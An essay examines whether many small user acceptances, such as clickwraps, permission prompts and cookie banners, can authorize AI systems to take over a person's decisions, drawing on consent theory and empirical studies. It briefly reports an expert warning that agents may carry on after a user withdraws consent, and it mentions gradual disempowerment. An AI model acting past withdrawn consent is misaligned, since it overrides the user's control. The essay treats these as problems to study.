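# Can accumulated user consent legitimize the gradual delegation of decisions to AI?

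## What it would take for many small acceptances to authorize AI control

Delegation means letting another party make or carry out decisions that were one's own. People have long delegated to employees, lawyers and relatives, and they now delegate to AI systems that can read a mailbox, fill in a form or spend money. They tend to do this in small steps, such as accepting terms of service, connecting an account, clicking "approve", choosing "don't ask again" or leaving a default in place. Accumulated consent is a series of these separate acceptances that someone then presents together as authority for the overall result. Whether they can authorize that result is partly a question about software, but most of the ideas that help to answer it are older and come from medical ethics, contract law and the theory of government.

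Suppose a woman called Ruth installs an AI assistant in January and ticks a box to accept its terms without opening them. (Lawyers call an online agreement accepted with a click a clickwrap agreement.) She lets the assistant draft replies to her email. In March, tired of pressing "send" on drafts she never changes, she lets it send them. In May she lets it pay household bills of up to $200. In September the cap leaves a $260 heating bill unpaid, so she removes the cap. In November her health insurance is up for renewal, the assistant offers to compare policies and pick one, and she clicks "approve". Her doctor doesn't work with the new insurer, so the assistant offers to choose another doctor, and she approves that too.

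For most of these steps, Ruth saw a permission prompt, a request by an AI agent for the user's approval before it acts. Each took her a few seconds to answer. By December the assistant runs her correspondence, her money and much of her medical care, and nobody has asked her whether she wants that. Nothing has gone wrong. The assistant pays the bills on time, and the new policy is cheaper and also covers her husband, though he approved none of these steps.

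### How consent changes what others may do

By consenting, a person permits something that would otherwise wrong them or be forbidden. A stranger who read Ruth's email and spent her money would wrong her and probably commit a crime. The company behind the assistant does much the same things, but does her no wrong if her consent is valid. Heidi Hurd's *The Moral Magic of Consent* (1996) describes this power as close to magical. In a line quoted in Daniel Solove's *Murky Consent* (2024), consent "turns a trespass into a dinner party; a battery into a handshake". A guest may do physically the same thing as a trespasser, but has a right to be there. On Hurd's account, a promise creates an obligation for the person who makes it, whereas consent gives someone else a right, which the consenting person can revoke.

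Hurd traces the moral effect of a nod or a click to autonomy, a person's government of her own life. In a later review of a book on the subject, *Was the Frog Prince Sexually Molested?* (2005), Hurd holds that acquiescence turns a wrong into a right only when it is an autonomous exercise of will, and so consent has to be a state of mind. In an old Massachusetts case, a woman joined a line of newly arrived immigrants receiving smallpox vaccinations, held out her arm, and got an injection she had not realised was coming. The doctor had every reason to think she agreed. Hurd would excuse the doctor for a reasonable mistake, but maintains that the injection still violated the woman's rights because she never chose it. A click, like that outstretched arm, is an outward sign that may or may not reflect a decision.

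Other philosophers identify consent with the outward sign. For Tom Dougherty, in *The Scope of Consent* (2021), consent is behaviour that expresses a person's will about how someone else acts. Ruth's click could then count as consent, and the remaining question would be whether that consent is valid. This definition is more convenient for discussing AI, since hardly anyone disputes that the user clicked. Dougherty's *Informed Consent, Disclosure, and Understanding* (2020) defines valid consent as consent that releases someone from a duty. To do that, it has to be informed and voluntary, come from someone competent to give it, and cover what the other party actually does. A person may lack competence because of youth, mental illness or sedation, but Ruth is an ordinary adult, so hers is not in doubt.

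### Legitimacy, legality and popularity

Legitimacy is the right to hold decision-making power. Philosophers developed the idea for states, and A. John Simmons, in *Justification and Legitimacy* (1999), distinguishes it from several qualities people often confuse with it. Even if a government is lawful, stable, good for its subjects and well liked, we can still ask what gives it the right to rule these particular people. Simmons builds on John Locke to answer that political power is legitimate only while its subjects have freely consented to it and it stays within the terms of their consent.

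Popularity is the hardest of these to distinguish from legitimacy. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) explains, social scientists who follow Max Weber use "legitimate" to describe what people believe about a regime. Simmons objects that a state could then make itself legitimate by indoctrinating its subjects. In reply, the paper *Legitimacy as Affirmation* defends the view that citizens who affirm a state in effect license it to coerce them, even though affirming is not the same act as consenting. If that is right, Ruth's contentment with her assistant counts more toward legitimacy than Simmons would allow.

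The distinctions carry over well enough to an assistant, even though, unlike a state, it has no police and Ruth can uninstall it. The terms she accepted may form an enforceable contract, she may be delighted with the results, and her bills do get paid. Whether anyone has the standing to choose her doctor is a separate question.

Consent is also only one source of such standing. The philosopher Joseph Raz grounds authority in service. In his view, an authority is normally legitimate if people act better on the reasons that already apply to them by following its directives than by judging for themselves. By that test, an assistant that reliably picked better insurance than Ruth would might have some claim to her deference even without her clicks. Defenders of accumulated consent instead say that her clicks give the assistant its authority, whether or not it chooses well.

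### The argument from accumulated consent

Set out in steps, the argument runs:

1. The user accepted each step.
2. Valid acceptance of a step authorizes that step.
3. Steps that are each authorized add up to an authorized whole.
4. So the control that the AI system ends up with is authorized.

Even if the argument succeeds, the control can still be unwise or bad for the user, since people can bind themselves unwisely, as Simmons grants. The argument depends most on two points. First, premise 1 is about acceptance and premise 2 is about valid acceptance, so a defender also has to show that the acceptances were valid. Second, premise 3 is a claim about wholes. It does not follow from anything about the single steps, and philosophers have tested it with separate thought experiments.

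The argument is attractive, and treating it as a trick that companies play would be a mistake. Dismissing Ruth's clicks tells a competent adult that her decisions about her own mail and money do not count. *Flawed Consent*, an essay on why liberals care so much about consent, says that requiring it is valuable because it lets people partly write their own life stories. Some people want a machine to deal with their insurance, while others would hate it.

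The argument also doesn't require an official to decide for everyone which tasks a person may hand over. Solove thinks most consent to the use of personal data is a fiction, but opposes replacing it with government rules fixed in advance, because such rules would give the government a great deal of control over people's lives. Some people gladly trade their data for discounts. Solove thinks autonomy requires some freedom to choose, even when the circumstances are imperfect and the choice is poor.

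People also normally extend trust gradually, as they see someone's work. An employer lets a new bookkeeper enter invoices, later approve them, and after a year or two sign cheques. By September, Ruth had months of the assistant's work to go on, which she had lacked in January. Users do seem to treat AI agents this way. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) describes granting permissions as a continuous evaluation of trust, in which users become markedly less willing to grant more after an agent makes a mistake. However, *Consent Chain Degradation in Embodied Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a paper on robots and AI agents, cites an experiment with 373 people in which a robot's competence was the main thing that led them to delegate. People may therefore hand over authority because a machine seems capable, regardless of what they have consented to.

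The best argument for small steps may come from medicine. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent*, bioethicists usually disapprove of a patient's general consent to whatever the physician thinks fit, and prefer specific consent to each decision. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) recommends something similar for AI: in high-stakes fields such as healthcare, an agent should get access only for the duration of the immediate task, with a human's approval where appropriate. Ruth gave half a dozen specific permissions, most of them after seeing how the earlier ones had worked out, and a defender can fairly argue that nothing more should be required of her. The comparison with medicine is imperfect, though, because a patient's consent to an operation ends when the operation does, while permission to "pay my bills" has no end date.

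### Five questions for every case

Whether a series of acceptances can authorize AI control depends on five questions, and the answers should meet a stricter standard when the stakes are higher. According to the encyclopedia's entry on informed consent, the need for robust consent in medicine tends to rise with the risk and impact of an intervention, and also when the practitioner has a conflict of interest or works unsupervised. Similarly, a click that is enough to let an AI draft an email may not be enough to let it choose a doctor.

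1. Was the person informed? Dougherty imagines a physician who does not mention that removing a patient's prostate will make him sterile. The patient signs the form, but the physician cannot appeal to the signature, because the physician owed the patient help in deciding and the failure to give it explains why he signed. By the same reasoning, if the assistant's maker took a commission from the insurer and kept quiet about it, and Ruth would have refused had she known, her "approve" would not protect the company. Philosophers disagree about what happens when the information was available and the person did not take it in. Some think that a fair opportunity to understand is enough. Others require actual understanding. For online terms almost everything turns on this, since so few people open them. Repetition makes matters worse through habituation, a weakening response to a repeated prompt,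 so that people accept without considering it.

2. Was there a real choice? On the usual philosophical definition, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, one person coerces another by threatening her with a serious loss if she refuses, measured against what she has now or what she ought to have. Having only one tolerable option is a harder case. A very sick person whose sole hope is an unpleasant drug can surely still consent to it, so a lack of good alternatives cannot always void consent. One proposal is that consent fails when the offer itself unfairly removes options. Ruth could have gone on pressing "send". Her position would change if her bank stopped taking payment instructions from people and accepted them only from assistants.

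3. Did the acceptance cover what followed? The scope of a consent is the range of actions that it covers. The philosopher Elise Woodard, in a *Review of Tom Dougherty, The Scope of Consent*, supposes that she lets a friend stay in her summer home. May the friend bring a partner, or a dog? One theory looks to what the owner meant to permit, another to what she successfully communicated. Dougherty looks to the evidence about how to interpret her words, including evidence that the friend ought to have gathered, if only by asking. Woodard doubts that ordinary people could apply this test or settle a dispute with it. Ruth's case needs some such test all the same. When she lifted the cap she was thinking of a heating bill, and it is unclear whether the permission stretched to the first year's premium on a policy she had never seen.

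4. Can the person take it back? Revocability is the practical ability to take back a consent or a delegated power. Medical ethics is strict about this: a patient who has agreed to a procedure many times may still refuse it today, and a research participant may leave a trial at any point. Ruth can switch off the assistant in a minute. The insurance contract may run for a year, however, her old doctor may have no room for her, and she may no longer know which bills are due. Where several agents work together the trouble spreads. Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues (2026), in *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI*, report a workshop of thirty experts and warn that when a user withdraws consent partway through a task, another agent may carry on as if it still held. Users themselves care about this. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), an interview and survey study of software practitioners, found that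 they want to know whether they can undo an agent's action, as well as whether it matched what they wanted.

5. Who else does it affect? Valid consent, on the account of the legal philosopher Dempsey, changes conduct so that it no longer wrongs the consenting person. That leaves everyone else's complaints where they were. Ruth's husband has a new insurer. Her friends' letters now go through a company's software, and she cannot waive their objections for them. Jenkins and colleagues raise the same difficulty about bystanders who never dealt with an agent and still feel the effects of what it does. The circle may be wider still. If millions of households do as Ruth did, one possible result is gradual disempowerment, a slow loss of human influence over the economy, culture and states as AI replaces human participation, without any sudden takeover.

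## The NameDrop experiment: agreeing to terms nobody read

Ruth accepted her assistant's terms without opening them, as nearly everyone does. The best-known evidence comes from *The Biggest Lie on the Internet* (2016), for which the communication scholars Jonathan Obar and Anne Oeldorf-Hirsch invented a social network called NameDrop and recorded how 543 undergraduates signed up for it. According to UConn Today's *The Privacy Paradox*, the students believed they were helping their university evaluate a real new site.

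Students could either join immediately, which also meant agreeing to the privacy policy, or open the policy first, and 74% joined immediately. The others spent an average of 73 seconds on the policy, which takes about 30 minutes to read. Everyone then had to go through the terms of service, which take 16 minutes to read, and spent an average of 51 seconds there. A few students who spent much longer raised these averages, and the median time on each document was 14 seconds. Overall, 97% accepted the privacy policy and 93% accepted the terms.

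Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch had planted two clauses in the terms. One allowed NameDrop to share users' data with employers and the US National Security Agency. The other assigned each user's first-born child to the company, and for users without children it stayed in force until 2050. Sovern reproduces the child clause in *Students Agree to Give Up First Born Child to Join Social Network*. The main finding, that 98% of the students missed these clauses, is inferred from their answers to an open question about concerns, in which nine students mentioned the child and 11 the data sharing. Nobody quizzed them on the text, so a student who saw the child clause, took it for a joke and wrote nothing would count as having missed it. But the median time on the page was 14 seconds, so there can't have been many such students.

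Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch (2022), in *Older Adults and "the Biggest Lie on the Internet"*, repeated the experiment with 500 Americans aged 50 and over. This time the terms required every user to give up a kidney within six months and pay for the surgery. Users without a spare kidney had to give up another body part, such as a hand or an eyeball. The terms were accepted by 83.4% of participants, and four people mentioned the clause as a concern. The privacy policy allowed NameDrop to switch on a user's camera or microphone at any time. It was accepted by 91.4%, most of whom didn't open it, and one person mentioned the camera and microphone access. In a companion survey, the same participants said they had spent about 15 minutes reading the privacy policies of sites such as Facebook and YouTube.

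### How the clickwrap leads people past the text

A clickwrap usually pairs a large "Join" or "Agree" button with small links to documents on other pages. In an essay for the blog ProMarket, Obar argues that users learn from this layout what to ignore. One student reasoned, "Because the print is so small, [I] assume it's not important." Others described clicking out of habit, without noticing. Obar and Magalashvili (2024) examined 50 clickwraps in *The Clickwrap as Platform Governance* and found a colourful accept button on every one. Obar suspects a commercial motive, because people who stop to read about data collection take longer to reach the parts of a site that make money.

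The button can't be the whole explanation, because NameDrop's terms of service had no skip option and the typical student still left the page after 14 seconds. The design seems to largely determine whether people open a document, while its length and dullness determine whether they read it. An eye-tracking study by Steinfeld, which Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch recount, fits this. Almost 80% of the participants who got only a link never clicked it, but those who were shown a 451-word policy directly looked at it for nearly a minute.

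### Whether people can consent to what they have not read

People can validly consent to something without knowing the details, but they need a fair idea of the kind of thing they are permitting. A diner who orders the chef's menu, for example, agrees to a fish course without knowing which fish it will be. So the fact that nobody read the terms doesn't show that nobody consented. The NameDrop students knew they were joining a social network that would hold their data and show their profiles to other people, and they plausibly consented to that much. But they had no reason to expect that joining would involve handing over a child. On Hurd's view that consent is a state of mind, they never consented to that clause. Dougherty holds that consent is outward behaviour, and on that view they did something that could count as consent, but it was uninformed and so probably not valid.

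Skipping the terms is also sensible. Economists call this rational ignorance, which means staying uninformed because finding out would take more effort than the knowledge is likely to be worth. NameDrop's two documents would have taken 46 minutes to read, the students could not have negotiated them, and such terms rarely matter. Even Brett Frischmann, a law professor and fierce critic of clickwraps, grants in Scientific American's *Electronic Contracts and the Illusion of Consent* that each click, taken alone, is "easily defensible". Cofone (2026) reaches a similar view in *The Privacy Paradox Is a Misnomer*, using an online field experiment. It found that when people say they value privacy but give their data away, their choices are consistent with incomplete information about uncertain risks.

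This means users aren't lazy for skipping the terms, and that some of their consent still counts. A person who knowingly skips the terms is taking a gamble, and people can consent to gambles when they have a rough sense of the stakes. But users with a good reason for not knowing about a clause still don't know about it. And if any sensible customer would skip the text, the company knows that and can hardly treat the click as evidence that the customer agreed to everything in it.

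Perhaps users who click "agree" mean "I accept whatever sites like this normally ask for". That would be a real decision, and it would cover many routine practices, such as storing posts and removing spam. A similar distinction is possible in contract law. In *The Contractual Death and Rebirth of Privacy*, Kar and Yu propose a method for telling which parts of a privacy policy add enforceable terms and which are boilerplate.

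What the industry considers normal may not be what users consider normal. King, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, studied six large American AI developers and found that all of them appear to train their models on users' chats by default. The practice is therefore customary in the industry, but users don't necessarily have it in mind when they sign up. Tao, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models*, cite a survey of 211 chatbot users in which 7% had opted out of training and many had mistaken expectations about what opting out or requesting deletion would do. With assistants that pick people's doctors, there is hardly any custom yet for users to accept.

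Obar concedes that NameDrop could hardly have collected a child or a kidney, and some people may skip terms because they trust the law to throw out anything monstrous. That trust is reasonable for such extreme demands, but not for the data-sharing clause, which is much less outlandish and which the students missed almost as often. Preston (2015) reviewed a decade of American cases and found that courts enforced online terms with little discussion of how long or dense they were, partly because no one expects consumers to read them.

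The low stakes of the experiment are a more serious worry. The older participants knew they were taking an academic survey, could delete the account afterwards, and moved on to the next page whichever button they chose. Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch acknowledge that trust in a university may have made people more willing to accept the terms. Sovern, citing an early draft of the student study, reports that even the nine who complained about the child clause signed up, which is hard to explain if they took the clause seriously. I would put little weight on the 93% and 83.4% figures as predictions of what people would accept on a real site.

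There is much stronger evidence that people don't read the terms. Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch cite a study by Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen, who tracked more than 48,000 visitors to software companies' websites in 2007 and found that fewer than 0.2% opened the terms. About a quarter of the NameDrop participants opened the privacy policy, so the experiment may have made people look more diligent than they are.

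### Whether reading would help

In a newer experiment, *Demonstrably Informed Consent in Privacy Policy Flows* (Ma, Rajtmajer and colleagues, 2026), 293 parents saw the privacy policy of a children's learning site and then took a six-question quiz. Parents who saw plain text typically spent ten seconds on it, and 17.4% of them passed by getting at least five answers right. Adding timed slides that recapped the key terms raised the pass rate to 41.7% and the typical reading time to 70 seconds. Better presentation seems to help, though more than half of the parents who saw the slides still failed.

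Three of the six groups could agree to the policy whatever their score, and 97.3% of the parents in those groups who failed still agreed. This is weaker evidence of blind consent than it looks, because these parents had just seen the correct answers. Across all the groups, 87.4% of those who passed also agreed. A defender of click-through consent can fairly conclude that most people would accept ordinary terms even if they understood them. But someone who would have agreed has not necessarily done so, and people who would accept ordinary terms might not accept unusual ones. The NameDrop results are mixed on whether reading changes minds. Students who declined the terms had spent 90 seconds longer on them than students who accepted, but there was no significant difference among the older adults.

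Daniel Solove's *Privacy Self-Management and the Consent Dilemma* (2013) raises a deeper objection that would hold even if everyone read carefully and every policy were clear. Part of the objection concerns scale. Solove compares users to students whose teachers each assign a reasonable amount of homework but together assign more than anyone could finish. Obar's submission to Canada's privacy commissioner, *The Biggest Lie on the Internet* (2016), repeats the comparison and adds that many people go online to escape their homework.

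*Demo* (2025), a paper on a tool for querying terms of service, reports a 2008 estimate by Aleecia McDonald and Lorrie Cranor that an American internet user would need 201 hours a year, or five working weeks, to read every policy she met. Across the country, that came to about $781 billion in lost productivity. The documents have hardly become manageable since. In *Unpacking "the Biggest Lie on the Internet"*, Obar (2024) measured the policies of 70 digital services and found that 57 would take an hour or more to read and 34 at least two hours. Those of the Canadian telecoms company TELUS would take over ten hours.

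The other part of Solove's argument is about aggregation. Someone gives one company her postcode, another her date of birth and a third her shopping list. None of these is sensitive on its own, but whoever combines them may be able to work out who she is and that she is ill. She could not have weighed that harm when she agreed to each request, because it depended on what other companies already held and on how someone would later use the combined data.

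Solove was writing about personal data, but the argument also applies to delegated decisions. Each prompt Ruth answered may have described a single permission accurately. Together, though, her permissions let the assistant learn of an illness from her email, look for different insurance and pay for it, and no prompt described that combination.

Ruth is giving a company power over her, and because the company has the full list of her permissions, it is in a better position than she is to see what they add up to. Her case therefore differs from that of a diner, whom we hold responsible for each dessert even though nobody shows him the lifetime total, because he gives no one power over him. Solove's point is a reason to doubt that Ruth's permission to pay the electricity bill, plus several others like it, amounts to a decision about the total power she gives the company, though each permission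 still stands.

### What the terms of AI services leave out

Even someone who read an AI service's terms carefully would struggle to find out what she was agreeing to. *Terms of (Ab)Use* (Pandit, Blankvoort et al., 2026) annotated the terms of six services, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, as they stood in November 2025. None clearly defined what the service does. All six companies promised 30 days' notice of changes to the terms, but they reserved the right to change the service itself without warning and made the user solely responsible for the outputs. If Ruth had spent a January evening reading terms like these, she would have learned that she was answerable for what the assistant wrote, but not that by the end of the year it would be offering to choose her doctor.

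She would also have had trouble knowing when she had finished reading. King and colleagues found that at least six separate policies governed OpenAI's use of chat data. Tao and colleagues found that AI developers' privacy policies were about 54% longer than those for traditional software and required college-level reading. They collected 22 versions of OpenAI's policy from February 2021 to June 2025, an average of one every two to three months, so a user who read the policy carefully on joining would soon have been subject to a different version.

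Some of the terms are useful. *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (Davidson, Burnat and colleagues, 2026) compared five providers and found that all but DeepSeek set special requirements for high-stakes uses. OpenAI and Anthropic, for instance, required human review in areas such as insurance and healthcare. Yet the companies' marketing can conflict with their terms. OpenAI's terms described its services as not intended for diagnosing or treating any health condition, and left users responsible for obeying the law if they used them for medical purposes anyway. In January 2026 the company launched ChatGPT Health, noting that over 230 million people a week were already asking ChatGPT about health and wellness. In a case like Ruth's, her own click on "approve" may be the only human review of the choice of insurer or doctor.

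## Cookie banners: consent given by habit

NameDrop asked each participant for consent once, but Ruth answered prompts for months. People who keep getting the same kind of request tend to stop considering it. Cookie banners are the best-studied example. A cookie is a small file that a website stores on a visitor's device, often so that advertisers can track the visitor across sites. European law has required consent for all but strictly necessary cookies since 2009. Banners spread quickly in 2018, when the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) raised the standard for consent, and by the middle of that year about 62% of popular European websites had one.

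### How a habit carries over from one dialog to another

Böhme and Köpsell studied the effect in *Trained to accept* (2010), before most of those banners existed. They tested twelve versions of a consent dialog on 80,000 users of an online privacy tool. Polite requests and buttons that presented the decision as voluntary lowered acceptance, although findings in social psychology suggested they would raise it. The more the dialog looked like a software licence agreement, the more often users accepted.

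Böhme and Köpsell attribute this to habituation. People installing a program typically have to accept a licence agreement to continue. After enough installations, they recognise the dialog by its look and press the button without reading. They then respond the same way to another dialog that looks the same, even if it asks for something different and they are free to refuse. To separate automatic answers from considered ones, the researchers looked at how long people took to respond and whether they opened the online help.

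If this is right, a company can gain acceptance through a habit it did not create. Software publishers had trained these users to accept, and the privacy tool benefited. Ruth, too, may have learned to press "approve" from years of dialogs that had nothing to do with approving an AI's actions.

Another possible explanation for the result about wording is that some users didn't know they could refuse until they read the button. In a survey of website visitors, *(Un)informed Consent* (Utz, Degeling and colleagues, 2019) found that a common reason for accepting cookies was the assumption that the site would otherwise be inaccessible. Under either explanation, the acceptances lost when the wording changed were poor ones, from people who had not considered the request or who thought they had no choice.

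### Pre-ticked boxes and missing buttons

The survey followed three experiments on 82,890 visitors to a German shopping site between November 2018 and March 2019. Visitors accepted tracking more readily when the banner offered a plain yes or no than when they had to allow cookies by category or company. Ticking the boxes in advance raised acceptance from 0.16% to 83.55%, according to the summary in *Dark Patterns after the GDPR* (Nouwens, Liccardi and colleagues, 2020).

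Pre-ticking the boxes can hardly have changed that many minds about tracking. Utz and colleagues describe a habit of clicking on anything that makes the notice go away, and this probably explains much of the gap between the two acceptance rates. Pressing the button without changing any boxes counts as accepting everything if they are pre-ticked and nothing if they are empty. The higher figure therefore overstates how many people wanted tracking. The lower one surely understates it, because accepting everything meant ticking every box.

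Nouwens and colleagues examined banners from five leading suppliers on 680 of the most visited websites in Britain. Only 11.8% met the minimum requirements the researchers drew from European law, under which, for example, a pre-ticked box is not valid consent. In their experiment with 40 people, removing the opt-out button from the first page raised consent by 22 to 23 percentage points, and putting more detailed choices there lowered it by 8 to 20 points.

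### What people chose when nothing pushed them

Those experiments covered one shop and 40 people. In *Designing Consent*, Farronato, Fradkin and Lin (2025) followed 563 American adults across thousands of websites. Participants installed a Chrome extension that showed its own cookie banner, replacing the site's banner if there was one. The extension passed their choice on to the site where technically possible. They knew this, so they had a reason to choose what they wanted. Each participant visited 20 assigned websites and then browsed as usual for a week.

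Whenever someone reached a new site, the extension picked one of six designs at random. The neutral banner had buttons for "accept all", "reject all" and "cookie settings". Other designs moved "accept all" or "reject all" into the settings menu, reordered the buttons, or greyed out everything except "accept all". Participants could also close any banner by clicking an X in the corner.

On the neutral banner, people accepted all cookies 65% of the time on the assigned sites and 61% of the time in ordinary browsing. They rejected all cookies 24% and 14% of the time, respectively. Moving "reject all" into the settings menu cut rejections by 17.8 percentage points on the assigned sites and 9.4 points in ordinary browsing, a drop of at least two-thirds in both cases. Moving "accept all" into the menu cut acceptances by 46 and 43 points, respectively. Changes of order and colour alone shifted acceptance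 by less than four points.

Hiding a button can therefore change what many people choose, but manipulation does not explain most acceptances, since people still accepted on a banner that didn't use it. The choices also followed sensible patterns. Participants accepted more often on sites they normally visited, and less often on adult, political and government sites. Of those who accepted, 38.6% cited trust in the website, 21.9% convenience and 17.6% making the site work properly. Fewer than 4% of participants were unsure what cookies do. A defender of accumulated consent can cite this as a case where quick clicks, repeated many times a week, often reflected what people actually thought.

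Still, most of these preferences were weak. When "accept all" was inside the settings menu, which took about four extra seconds to open, acceptances fell by about 70%. Confusion may explain part of the drop, because real websites don't hide that button. But many people seem to have been willing to allow tracking only if it didn't take an extra four seconds. People can consent to things they barely care about, but such consent carries less weight when the stakes are higher.

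Some of the choices were also mistakes. In ordinary browsing, people closed the neutral banner 22% of the time without choosing an option. Of the participants, 52.2% believed that closing a banner meant rejecting cookies, and 21.7% believed it meant accepting them. American websites normally treat closing the banner as acceptance, so a person who closed it to refuse would usually have been tracked anyway.

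Farronato and colleagues also looked for habituation, and the evidence is mixed. They showed some participants a banner at most once every ten minutes and others at most once an hour. The first group saw banners on 53% of the sites they visited and the second on 30%, but the two groups made similar choices. The researchers acknowledge that this difference in exposure may have been too small to matter, and a week is short compared with the years over which people form such habits. The share of banners that people closed rose by about two percentage points a day, most likely because participants lost interest in the study.

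If habit contributed to that rise, it made people dismiss the banner more often rather than accept it. This fits what happened with the pre-ticked boxes. Habit leads people to the quickest way to close the prompt, and whoever designs the prompt decides whether that counts as consent.

The 61% and 65% figures may not accurately reflect what the public wants. The participants knew that researchers were watching, and people who will install an extension that records their browsing are probably more relaxed about tracking than average. Farronato and colleagues cite other studies of neutral banners that found even higher acceptance, between 77% and 83%. Acceptance was around 44% for Apple's tracking prompt, which discourages sharing.

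### What a single choice would be worth

Farronato and colleagues then estimated how much better off people would be under different rules. From users' choices, they inferred how much users valued accepting, rejecting or customising cookies, and how much they disliked an extra click. They converted these values into dollars using the time the click took and what participants earned. Only the differences between the estimates for different rules are meaningful.

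| Rule | Average benefit per user per week |
|---|---|
| "Reject all" in the settings menu; closing means accepting (usual in the US) | $2.03 |
| Neutral banner; closing means rejecting (the European norm) | $2.58 |
| Neutral banner; closing means accepting | $2.65 |
| The same banner, if users know what closing means | $2.89 |
| Every site rejects cookies, with no choice for users | $4.98 |
| Every site accepts cookies, with no choice for users | $5.81 |
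| One choice in the browser for all sites | $6.63 |

A single choice in the browser is worth about $3.70 a week more than the best banner, mostly because it saves time. People spent 7.34 seconds on a neutral banner in ordinary browsing and visited 53 different sites a week. Banners would match the browser setting only if people could deal with each one in 0.64 seconds. In the closing survey, 62.4% of participants said they would prefer a tool that answered all banners for them, and 13.4% preferred to answer site by site.

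The two rules that give users no choice also do better than every banner in dollar terms. Forcing tracking on everyone is worth about $2.90 a week more than the best banner, although the 18% of users who strongly dislike tracking would be much worse off than with their own browser setting. So the dollar figures measure how well people fare, not whether they have authorized anything. Someone who thinks authority comes from serving people well could accept this result as a reason to stop asking, if banners were the only way to ask, but no benefit would be large enough to justify that to someone who thinks authority comes from consent.

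The advantage of the browser setting also depends on how it would work. Farronato and colleagues assume, but did not test, that nobody dismisses the browser's question and that its design is free of manipulation. If the setting were misleading, a user's mistake would apply to every website, instead of only one as with a banner.

### Europe's attempt to replace banners with a signal

The European Commission proposed a version of this idea in November 2025 in the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to digital law. Its Article 88a would have moved the cookie rules for personal data into the GDPR and allowed more uses without consent. Websites would have had to let users refuse with one click and, after a refusal, wait six months before asking again for the same purpose. Article 88b would have required websites to follow an automatic browser signal, so that people could state their preferences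 once.

The sooner a site asks again after a refusal, the more chances it has to get a yes by mistake. Suppose a site asks again after every no and stops once it gets a yes, and a visitor who dislikes tracking presses the wrong button one time in ten. After 22 banners, the chance that the site has a yes is about 90%. A six-month wait would allow two banners in the first year, for a 19% chance. An acceptance obtained through repeated asking reflects the site's persistence more than the visitor's wishes. The privacy group noyb accuses the tracking industry of relying on this kind of annoyance, as well as on hidden "no" buttons.

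In June 2026 the Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, removed the browser signal from its draft. The draft kept the one-click refusal and the six-month wait, according to PPC Land, a news site about online advertising. Germany, France and Poland had asked for the signal's removal, noyb reports, and Google had lobbied against the signal. *E.U. Privacy Organizations Launch Initiative to Kill Cookie Consent Banners* (Heer, 2026) quotes Google calling it a "proven-failed architecture". Websites did largely ignore an earlier browser signal, Do Not Track, but they were not required to honor it. Privacy laws in twelve US states back its successor, Global Privacy Control.

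According to noyb, the banners exist because the tracking industry profits from them. It says that only 3% to 10% of people want tracking, while manipulative banners get consent rates of up to 90%. The claim about manipulative banners fits the experiments well. The 3% to 10% figure is hard to reconcile with the 61% who accepted on a neutral banner, even allowing for an American sample that was probably less worried about privacy than most. The number of people who want tracking may well be far smaller than the number who will tolerate it when asked, and only an answer to the site's request counts as consent.

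Publishers and advertisers objected to the proposed consent rules. In Agence Europe's *European media associations call for changes to consent model*, the European Broadcasting Union and other media organisations warn that the rules would harm media services. Markeviciute reports in *The EU's plan to tackle 'cookie fatigue'* that some in the technology industry fear browser makers would become gatekeepers between websites and their users. Small businesses might also have to replace personalised advertising with ads matched to the page, which she describes as less effective and more expensive.

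The worry about gatekeepers is reasonable, since whoever designs the browser's question would control the defaults and buttons that each website controls now. The media's objection is weaker, because the Commission had exempted media companies from obeying the signal. But the exemption also weakens noyb's promise to get rid of banners, because people who had refused tracking in their browser could still have seen one every time they opened a news site.

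The Council settled its negotiating position on 21 October 2026 and struck out both articles (Rijo 2026, *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*). Under its position, websites would have to wait four months after a refusal before asking again, and six purposes would need no consent, including measuring ads that match the page's content. For the visitor who accepts by mistake one time in ten, a four-month wait means three banners in the first year and a 27% chance of consenting unintentionally.

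None of this is law yet. The European Parliament expects to have a position in February 2027, and negotiations with the Council can start only after that. Stroebele Romero (2026) reports in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* that the two members leading Parliament's work on the package, Marina Kaljurand and Aura Salla, have more than 1,500 amendments to get through. Kaljurand rejects any compromise on data protection, while Salla wants real deregulation. A coalition of 19 civil society groups, businesses and academics is campaigning to bring the signal back.

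### What a general answer can cover

Consent given through a single browser signal may also be neither specific nor informed for the sites that later rely on it. Under European law, as Nouwens and colleagues explain, people must consent to particular purposes and know which organisations will process their data. Someone who sets her browser to "accept" in January can't know which sites she will visit in June or what they will do with her data. Her one decision may be more careful than fifty clicks on banners, but it is about tracking in general.

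This is a much bigger problem for a general yes than for a general no. Consent releases other people from a duty, so it matters who they are and what they may now do, whereas a refusal leaves their duties unchanged. A householder can put a "no junk mail" sticker on the door without knowing who might have sent some. Ruth could have told her assistant in January never to sign a new contract without asking her, even if she didn't know which contracts would come up. An instruction to sign whatever seemed sensible would have been just as quick to give but much harder to rely on later.

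noyb replies that the Commission's plan still let people consent to particular websites and purposes, so that someone could accept tracking by a newspaper she likes and refuse it to Google. The coalition wants to go further and make signals binding for each company and each purpose, as Rijo (2026) reports in *19 groups ask EU to re-insert the cookie banner fix*. That would make the answers more specific, but people would have more questions to answer. Some existing banners already list up to 400 advertising companies, and few people would go through such a list in their browser settings either.

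People pay more attention to consent prompts when there are fewer of them, but each prompt is then less specific. A short list of purposes may be the best available compromise. The visitors Utz and colleagues surveyed preferred choosing by category to choosing by company, and wanted more control than a yes or no without being interrupted on every site. In the American experiment, only about 3% of choices on the neutral banner were selective. Of the people who chose selectively, 83% allowed cookies for preferences and functionality and 7% allowed them for advertising. Some of the people who clicked "accept all" might have made the same distinction if it had taken one click.

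## Claude Code's permission prompts: from approving actions to delegating approval

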